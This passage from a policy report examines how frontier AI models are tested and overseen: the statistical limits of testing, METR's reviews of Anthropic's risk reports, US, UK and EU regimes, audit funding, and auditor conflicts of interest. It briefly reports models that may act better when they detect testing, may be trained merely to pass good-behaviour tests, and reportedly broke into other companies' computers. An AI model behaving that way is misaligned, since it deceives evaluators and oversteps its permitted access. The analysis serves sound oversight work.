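The formula does not apply to deliberate misuse, because attackers do not choose their requests at random. If one request in a billion gets past a safeguard, 30,000 ordinary requests will almost certainly not include it. But an attacker who finds that request can repeat it as often as he likes and publish it. Red-teaming is the better test here, and its value depends on how hard and how skilfully the testers searched. Even a long search, like the one before Fable 5's launch, can miss things.

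The risk can be very different when the users differ from the testers. Suppose the clinic's software injures one healthy patient in 100,000 but one in 500 of those with kidney disease, who make up 5% of the clinic's patients. The overall risk is then about 1.1 in 10,000. If the trial admits only healthy volunteers, there is a 26% chance of seeing an injury in 30,000 renewals, and the clinic would learn nothing from that injury about the risk to patients with kidney disease. Staged trials have this weakness by design, because a careful sponsor starts with the people least likely to come to harm.

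Assuming that the renewals are independent can also be misleading, because software tends to repeat the same mistake in the same circumstances. If the 30,000 renewals are mostly repeats of a few hundred common situations, the clinic has learned a lot about those situations but very little about any others.

When the supplier updates the product, the count of clean uses, strictly speaking, goes back to zero, unless there is good reason to think the old results still apply. Assuming they do may be reasonable after a change to a button's colour, but hardly after a change of model. A clinic that handles 30,000 renewals a year and gets a new model every six months collects 15,000 uses of each version. That gives it a 78% chance of seeing at least one injury that occurs once in 10,000 uses before the version is replaced. Safeguards can also stop matching what testers examined. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's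 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material, used to defend against chemical and biological misuse.

### Why tests of frontier models prove less

Testers of frontier models often worry about an event that has never happened, such as a model helping to disable a power grid. They cannot keep running trials until it happens, so they test whether the model has the abilities it would need. Completing a hard task shows that the model has the ability that the task requires. Failing is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because it might have succeeded with better instructions, better tools or more time.

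Testers also run out of hard tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread complicated instructions and chose poor measures of success. METR said a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

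Outside testers usually get little of any of these. METR (2026) could use Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release. It relied mainly on background knowledge and on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR (2026) also had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5, and used five tasks. It evaluated the model's effect on AI research and did not try to assess whether the model would behave as its developer intended.

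More time would help less if the tests no longer distinguish between models with different abilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic already had this problem in February, when its models were passing most of its tests of autonomous work. It then relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that the models posed very little risk of automating research dangerously. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion.

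A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic published that report in August 2026. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from milder forms. For the severe form, Anthropic claimed only that its safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

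METR's review appeared in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe it as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked the company's argument without running new tests. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR made minor changes and kept its conclusions.

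Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic was probably right about the risk as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the models' training or Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

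That last doubt is the most damaging, because a test proves little if a dangerous product would probably have passed it too. The clinic's test with 300 renewals has this defect, since software that injures one patient in 10,000 would pass it 97% of the time. Nobody can calculate that percentage for misalignment. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026).

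Limited ability is easier to check, because a model that keeps failing at long projects fails in everyday work as well as in tests. But this reason gets weaker with each new model. Mythos 5 was one of the main models in Anthropic's report, and in June METR had not found the limit of the model's abilities with its own tasks. Anthropic also concedes that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. So METR's agreement in October covers the models of July, and it would be a mistake to apply it to their successors.

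METR has since had much more access to Anthropic's information, for a separate assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even with better access, much of the evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily judge between those interpretations.

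## Who tests AI systems now, and who can stop a release?

METR tests Anthropic's models with Anthropic's permission and cannot stop Anthropic from releasing them. Government testers in the United States and Britain are in much the same position. As of early December 2026, the United States, Britain and the European Union do not require developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model. But a government can stop a model without a permit system, as the US government did in June.

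### Federal tests in the United States

The federal government's specialist testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. NIST made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for publishing the results. The agreements gave the testers access to the models but no authority over their release.

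A tester without a veto can still affect a release by publishing its findings, because customers and legislators may react. CAISI may no longer be able to do this. In a letter published on 30 June, Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

By then President Trump had set up a second scheme, which gives security agencies the main role. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which requires officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government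 access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

Thirty days would be about twice as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1, and the government's testers can use secret knowledge of real attacks. But the scheme covers only hacking. A model could pass easily and still help someone make a biological weapon, or pursue aims that its developer never intended. The order also attaches no consequence to a bad result, and it expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

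The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, lists several ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model. A major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. The order also came with no new money. If federal computers hold sensitive details of the most capable models, attackers have a reason to break into those computers.

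On 3 August, a White House official said that the US government had finalized its voluntary AI safety tests. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers. The official did not explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House also had not disclosed when companies would start using the framework.

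On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the White House framework for testing AI models. They ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, and their request appears in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. They accepted that national security might justify withholding some of the framework, but they wanted to see its standards, requirements and structure. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished a day later.

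Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because developers could train models on them and attackers could learn from them. Keeping the general standard for passing secret is much harder to defend, because outsiders who hear that a model has passed cannot tell whether a dangerous model would have passed too.

### The order that shut down two models

On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued an export control order that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was unrelated to these tests.

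The Commerce Department used an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence for something other companies may still do without one. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, the department relied on a power to set interim controls on technologies essential to national security, and on a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services.

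The Commerce Department's directive stretched its export controls in two ways. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its trained parameters or source code, as a controlled technology. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside.

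Ten days before the June directive, Trump had issued an executive order that disclaimed any licensing regime for AI models. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) describes the directive as a move to create one. Strictly speaking, the two documents are compatible, because the order's disclaimer applies only to its section on frontier models and another clause preserves departments' existing powers. A developer would be unwise to read the disclaimer as a promise that nobody will stop a release.

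A tip from a US company apparently prompted the directive. According to press reports that Mayer Brown cites, the company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also mentions the tip, and observes that the executive order gave Commerce, the department that stopped the models, only a consultative role in the new tests. The agencies in charge of testing had no power under the order to stop the models.

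The government did not publish its directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that some people suspected officials of singling Anthropic out, because the Department of War had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February. It suggests that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by explaining what the threat was, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other models had the same weakness. LBC (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but outsiders could not check the claim without knowing the standard.

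After this, the government could get a release restricted by asking, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI limited the launch voluntarily, but it had just seen a competitor lose two products overnight. Mayer Brown quotes OpenAI as calling the limited launch a "short-term step" towards wider release.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them,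 according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the president's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
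- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The White House wants the controls to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. That is a sensible priority after the summer's break-ins, but Stan notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors may also have few standards to apply at first, because the minimum standards are due a month after the companies hire the auditors. Each company chooses its own auditor, and a critical report would not oblige it to delay a launch.

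### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK government set up a testing body in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. Its staff test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping with chemical and biological weapons, and look for ways around the models' safeguards. They have often had access to a model before its release, and they publish some of their findings. Developers give this access voluntarily, and the institute cannot demand access to a model or block its release.

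A tester in that position cannot control the order in which testers get access to a model either. In September 2026 the press reported that the US government had asked to test new models first. If developers agree and keep their launch dates, British testers will have less time.

### Publication, audits and permission

A law can make a developer publish how it handles risk, submit to an outside audit, or wait for permission to release a system. The frontier-AI laws in force or about to take effect mainly require publication.

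| Law | Must the developer publish? | Must an outsider audit it? | Does it need permission to release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes, a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | No, but it must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, a safety framework | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Yes, a safety framework | Yes, every year from 2028 | No |
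| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025 | Only a summary of the training data; the Commission can ask for test records | No, but the Commission can test the model itself | No, but the Commission can act to restrict or withdraw the model |

California and New York place their heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The clinic's supplier, which is small and builds on another firm's model, would have none of these duties.

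Publishing a framework has some force in California because the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of it. But the company writes the framework itself. The attorney general can enforce a promise not to release a model that scores above a certain level on a hacking test, but has very little to enforce if the company promises only to consider the results carefully. A cautious lawyer will recommend the vaguer promise. Enforcement therefore depends a lot on how strictly officials read these frameworks. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the law will matter elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

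New York nearly went further. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, although each developer would still have made the first judgement about its own model. The governor and legislators dropped this ban from the final version.

The law firm Morrison Foerster calls Illinois's SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor can catch a company that doesn't follow its published framework, which people who only read the framework cannot do. But Anthropic released at least three versions of Mythos in 2026, so an annual audit could easily be finished after the model it covers has been replaced. Annual audits are better suited to checking a company's routines, such as whether it runs the tests it promised, than to deciding whether a particular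 model is safe.

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to stop a frontier model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The developer must tell the Commission about the model, test it (including by attacking its safeguards), reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate the model, and ask the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

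Unlike a drug company, an AI developer in Europe may release a model unless the European Commission intervenes. If the Commission is short of staff or slow to notice a problem, the model stays on the market.

Congress might also weaken the state laws before the Illinois audits begin. In June 2026 legislators released *The Great American AI Act*, a bipartisan discussion draft. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, reports that it would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. According to the Congressional Research Service, the draft covers transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models. A separate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require certain AI models to be evaluated before deployment.

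### Who should be able to stop a release?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to have much more power than it has under any of these American schemes. In June 2026 he proposed regulating frontier AI somewhat like aviation, where a new type of aircraft needs a certificate before it carries passengers. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

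The wait and the power over training would cover the risks of internal use, which a veto on release would not. Amodei does not want a general pause in AI development.

OpenAI has proposed an evaluator that cannot veto a release. A company may show such an evaluator more, because a bad report cannot block the launch. The evaluator can also be frank about uncertain evidence, because it doesn't have to approve or reject the release. In its October review, for example, METR could criticise Anthropic's evidence and still agree with the company's conclusion. A regulator with a veto would have had to decide which of those judgements mattered more. But if an evaluator without a veto finds a serious danger and the company disagrees, the company can release the model anyway.

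Another proposal would leave the final decision with federal agencies but have outsiders check the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. It suggests giving the assessment to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and having NIST publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. These centres take no money from AI developers and already have secure buildings and technical staff. But they depend on the Defense Department, so they would guard better against pressure from companies than from the government.

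Supporters of voluntary vetting can argue that it starts quickly, needs no new statute and lets officials change the tests as models change. Stanciuc (2026) stresses in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the government is inviting developers to take part, not compelling them. But the government has already stopped two models, using an export law that Congress did not write for this purpose, so after June it is hard to see the American choice as one between a veto and no veto. A statute could at least specify who decides, on what evidence, how quickly, and how a developer can appeal.

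Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. The suspicion is reasonable when the head of a leading AI company proposes the rules. Anthropic already employs people who write risk reports and work with outside testers, and a new competitor would have to hire such people.

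One reply, as with drug-style approval, is that a high threshold would exempt small developers. The waiting period would also hurt the leading company most, and that may well be Anthropic. These points answer the worry about start-ups better than the worry about the handful of large companies, since the leader might happily accept a delay that also held back its closest rivals. Much would depend on who designed the tests and whether smaller developers could see them.

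Voluntary vetting is open to the same charge. ARI and its co-signatories warned that a framework shared only with the largest AI companies could "enable regulatory capture", because smaller and open-source developers would not know what the government expected of them. The June directive raises a similar worry, because one company's private complaint apparently led officials to shut down another company's products, and there was no published standard for judging the complaint.

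## Who pays for testing?

Developers pay for most of the tests on their own AI systems, while taxpayers and donors pay for many of the independent ones. Who pays can affect the results, because a tester that depends on a funder may hesitate to displease it.

### What a test costs

The computing needed for testing can be cheap. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 attempts in all, for about $40,000. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, explains that testing takes far less computing than training because a tester only has to run a finished model.

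Expert labour usually costs more than computing. If a doctor charges \$5 to check each of the clinic's prescription renewals, checking 600 costs \$3,000 and checking 30,000 costs \$150,000. The software might produce each renewal for a few cents. Testing frontier models requires experts whom developers also want to hire, at salaries that governments struggle to match. Some tests also need secure facilities. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may require classified information, computers that outsiders cannot access and staff with security clearance. Khan expects shortages of experts and classified computing to limit a government tester more than a shortage of raw computing power.

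A government also needs staff who can judge other people's results. For instance, METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report depended on reviewers who could find the flaws in the company's argument. Without such staff, a regulator could learn very little from the documents it receives, even if it gets every one it asks for.

Delay may be the developer's largest cost from testing. Suppose a new model would bring in \$10 million a day. Holding it back for 30 days, the longest period of early government access under the June executive order, would postpone \$300 million of revenue. That is almost four times what Britain spends on its AI Security Institute in a year. Many customers would buy later, so the developer would lose only part of the \$300 million, but it could lose more if a rival launched first. A developer may therefore care more about how quickly a tester works than about what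 it charges.

### Taxpayers

Britain pays for its AI Security Institute out of the science budget. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) allotted the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, to "maintain current operations". Inflation will reduce what this money buys, while the institute will probably have more models to test and harder questions to answer about them.

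The United States spends much less than Britain. Congress gave NIST \$55 million for AI work in fiscal year 2026, including \$10 million for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which requests more money. The Associated Press calculated that CAISI's allocation was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

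The Trump administration has asked to raise CAISI's budget from \$11 million to \$28 million in fiscal year 2027, partly to test commercial models for hacking ability and for chemical and biological threats, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The same request would cut NIST's total budget from about \$1.85 billion to \$854 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding. Khan estimates that the draft Great American AI Act implies about \$100 million a year. If either bill passes, Congress will still have to appropriate the money separately.

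A tester funded by taxes has to please politicians rather than developers. CAISI got a new director in April 2026 but lost him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials would soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

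A testing law can also fail if the agency doing the tests is underfunded. OpenAI wants the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, but would let the developer release the model anyway if CAISI misses its deadline. Congress could then keep the requirement but fund too few staff to finish evaluations on time. Khan objects that the requirement would be weakest whenever CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead.

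Donors pay for some testing. METR relies mainly on donations and does not charge developers for its evaluations, so it does not depend on them for income. It still depends on them for access to their models, which they provide for free.

### Fees to the regulator

American drug companies help pay for the regulator that reviews their products. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists the fees for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. A company pays \$4,600,753 when it submits an application that needs clinical data, and half that for one that does not. It then pays \$416,857 a year for each approved product, up to five per application.

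Companies pay the application fee before the FDA decides, and an unfavourable decision does not entitle them to a refund. The agency sets its rates to meet a revenue target, so approving more drugs mostly spreads the yearly charge across more products instead of raising more money. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* puts the base target at about \$1.5 billion. Fees supply roughly 70% of the money for drug review, according to ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025).

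Reviews have become much faster since Congress introduced the fees in 1992. They used to take more than 29 months on average. The median is now 12 months for standard applications and eight for urgent ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The Chamber is a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the fees, but academic research has reached similar conclusions. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a survey of earlier studies, cites work by Olson that linked the fees to shorter reviews and work by Carpenter and colleagues that linked the extra staff to better performance. If the extra staff made the difference, reviews could have become just as fast with taxpayers funding those staff instead.

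It is harder to tell whether the fees have made the FDA less independent. The share of drugs it approved rose from 60% in the early 1990s to 80% by 2000, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, an article for emergency doctors. This could be because companies submitted better applications or because reviewers became more lenient. David Graham, who spent almost 20 years on drug safety at the agency and helped get ten drugs off the market, said its mission was "to approve drugs and make industry happy", in *What Can We Learn from Medical Whistleblowers?*. However, he was only one employee, and an unhappy one.

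The deadlines that came with the fees may matter more than the money. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the analysis. If the finding is right, an AI regulator that promised quick decisions in return for fees could approve models before it had finished checking them.

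Companies also get to bargain every five years, when Congress must renew the fees after talks between the FDA and the industry. The current law expires on 30 September 2027. Slides from FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* describe the talks as covering improvements to the review process, with "no discussion of policy". But for a company, a review deadline is such an improvement, and it can change how carefully reviewers work.

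The FDA is still subject to politics even though it collects fees. By July 2025 the Trump administration had eliminated 3,500 of its jobs, nearly 20% of the workforce, according to ITIF. Congress foresaw that it might be tempted to let fees replace taxes. The FDA may therefore spend the fees only if public spending on drug review stays at or above its adjusted 1997 level, according to the agency's financial report for 2025.

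To raise \$100 million a year for CAISI from fees of the same size, Congress would need about 22 applications a year. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so each would have to submit four or five models a year or pay a flat \$20 million. Either way, five companies would supply the whole budget, and each would have more influence over the tester than a typical drug company has over the FDA. A permanent fee would reduce that influence because there would be no renewal to negotiate.

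### A tester the firm chooses

In both the annual audits in Illinois and the audits promised to the White House, the company hires and pays its own auditor, as is usual in business. This costs the government almost nothing, and the company can look for an auditor who understands its product. But the auditor has an incentive to go easy on the company in order to be hired again the next year.

The arrangement can produce bad audits even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. A company that consults one auditor has a 20% chance of getting a pass. If it can quietly consult five and hire the one it likes best, the chance that at least one will pass the model is

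$$1-0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

Banks did something like this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors once paid for ratings, but since the 1970s bond issuers have mostly paid for them. Banks that bundled home loans into securities could ask several agencies what rating they would give, then pay for the one they preferred. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), in *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report*, found that one agency, Moody's, gave its highest rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. It later downgraded 83% of those it had rated this highly in 2006.

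The conflict of interest was one cause, but the agencies also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. An agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to some securities, but the final law only ordered a study, and issuers still choose which agencies rate their securities.

The failure of mortgage ratings became visible when borrowers stopped paying, but a lenient AI audit may never come to light if the danger it missed is rare or if nobody can trace an injury back to the model. Companies will also have few auditors to choose from at first, because hardly anyone is qualified to audit a frontier developer. Khan suggests that government staff could do the audits because there are so few developers, and could perhaps start sooner than a new private industry.

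### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix this conflict comes from Gujarat, in western India, where the state required polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

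The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010, and kept the other 240 on the old one. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the new system and paid the auditor from a central pool, at a fixed rate meant to cover the work. A second team measured some of the same chimneys and pipes again without warning the auditor. In the second year, the researchers paid auditors more for accurate readings.

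Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Some auditing firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from finding better auditors.

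The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The experiment shows that honest audits can change what companies do, provided the companies expect a regulator to act on the results.

For AI, the most useful result is that the same auditors behaved differently when the rules for selecting and paying them changed. But Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements or the bonus for accuracy. A law that copied only the central pool might achieve less than the experiment did.

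The experiment's repeat measurements would also be harder to copy in AI testing. A second team can rerun a hacking test or put the clinic's old requests through the software again, but it cannot measure the risk from a misaligned model, because there is no agreed way to do so and no legal limit to compare the result with. That would also make it impossible to pay testers a bonus for accuracy. Random assignment needs a supply of interchangeable testers, and frontier AI has very few. The experiment is a better guide for products such as the clinic's software, which many small suppliers sell and many testers could check against the same set of old requests.

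### A pooled levy

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that frontier developers pay for their examinations through a fund that the regulator runs, so that a developer could not punish a critical examiner by withholding the fee. Examiners would rotate, and no private examiner could earn more than a set share of its revenue from any one developer.

Government staff would do all the examining at first, because ARI sees no healthy market of private examiners. If one emerged, each developer would eventually have two private examiners for each type of risk, one it chose and one the government assigned. A marked difference between their findings would lead to a review. This would expose a developer that had picked a lenient examiner, though not if both examiners missed the same problem. The government would keep doing some examinations and would always decide whether a developer's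 safety plan was good enough.

The limit on revenue would be difficult to set. An examiner that worked only for five frontier developers would earn at least 20% of its income from one of them, however evenly it divided its time. ARI would adjust the limit to the size of the market, which probably means a loose limit in the early years, when examiners would have the fewest other customers. The pool would also give the regulator control over who gets work. An official who disliked an examiner's findings could assign it fewer companies, so a law would need to set the rules for assignment or make assignment random, as in Gujarat.

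### Small firms

A fixed fee hurts small companies most. The FDA may waive the application fee for a small business's first drug, and it charges small makers of medical devices a quarter of the normal rate. RAPS lists the fees for fiscal year 2027, which would matter to the clinic's supplier if the FDA treated the supplier's software as a device.

| Type of application | Normal fee | Small-business fee |
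|---|---|---|
| Full application, for the riskiest devices | \$636,732 | \$159,183 |
| New kind of device with low or moderate risk | \$191,020 | \$47,755 |
| Device much like one already on sale | \$28,653 | \$7,163 |

ARI's plan would exempt small firms because it covers only companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least $10^{26}$ calculations and have spent at least \$100 million on training in the past year. Khan warns that such rules can still act as a "tollbooth" when a start-up reaches the frontier. If five developers shared CAISI's \$100 million equally, a newcomer that had just crossed ARI's threshold would owe \$20 million, a fifth of what it spent on training. Charging in proportion to training costs would make the newcomer's share much smaller.

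The EU's AI Act gives small companies free access to its regulatory sandboxes, except for unusual costs. Small companies based in the EU also get priority over larger applicants. The Act requires bodies that check high-risk systems to charge small providers less. These rules lower the price of supervision, but the company still pays for the test itself. If the clinic's supplier entered a sandbox free of charge, it would still owe doctors \$150,000 for checking 30,000 renewals.

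Governments could exempt the supplier from the test as well, but a small firm's mistake would hurt the cyclist in the earlier example as badly as a large firm's. A grant towards the doctors' bill would help the supplier without moving the risk onto the cyclist. Larger firms could fund the grant through a levy, or taxpayers could, since the public also benefits when a small competitor can afford to prove that its product is safe.

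## What has road testing of self-driving cars shown about responsibility?

A company that wants to test self-driving cars in California must first show that it can pay anyone it injures. The state's Vehicle Code, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 38750*, requires \$5 million of insurance, a surety bond (another firm's promise to pay if the tester does not), or proof that the company can cover that sum itself. The company must also qualify before it can test without a driver in the car. California has run this kind of staged testing since 2014, and several things have gone wrong in that time.

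### California's three permits

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues a separate permit for each step. The table gives the requirements for ordinary cars under rules the DMV adopted in April 2026.

| Permit | Who watches the car | What must come first | May the company charge passengers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained safety driver at the wheel | Tests in controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads | No |
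| Testing without a driver | Staff who monitor the car remotely | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | No |
| Public deployment | Remote staff, if the car has no driver | Another 50,000 miles, without a driver | Yes, but a robotaxi service also needs permission from the utilities commission |

All three permits require proof of funds, and the Vehicle Code sets the amount at \$5 million for deployment too.

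The mileage requirements are new, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They are also low, since a car that injured people at ten times the recorded rate for human drivers would have a 46% chance of covering 100,000 miles without injuring anyone.

The DMV therefore has to rely on other evidence. Companies must now submit a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car does not pose an unreasonable risk. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the safety case must address at least 14 topics and that the DMV may bring in outside experts to judge it. The rules do not define "unreasonable risk", which gives officials a lot of discretion. A company also needs new approval for any of seven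 kinds of change, such as operating on different days of the week.

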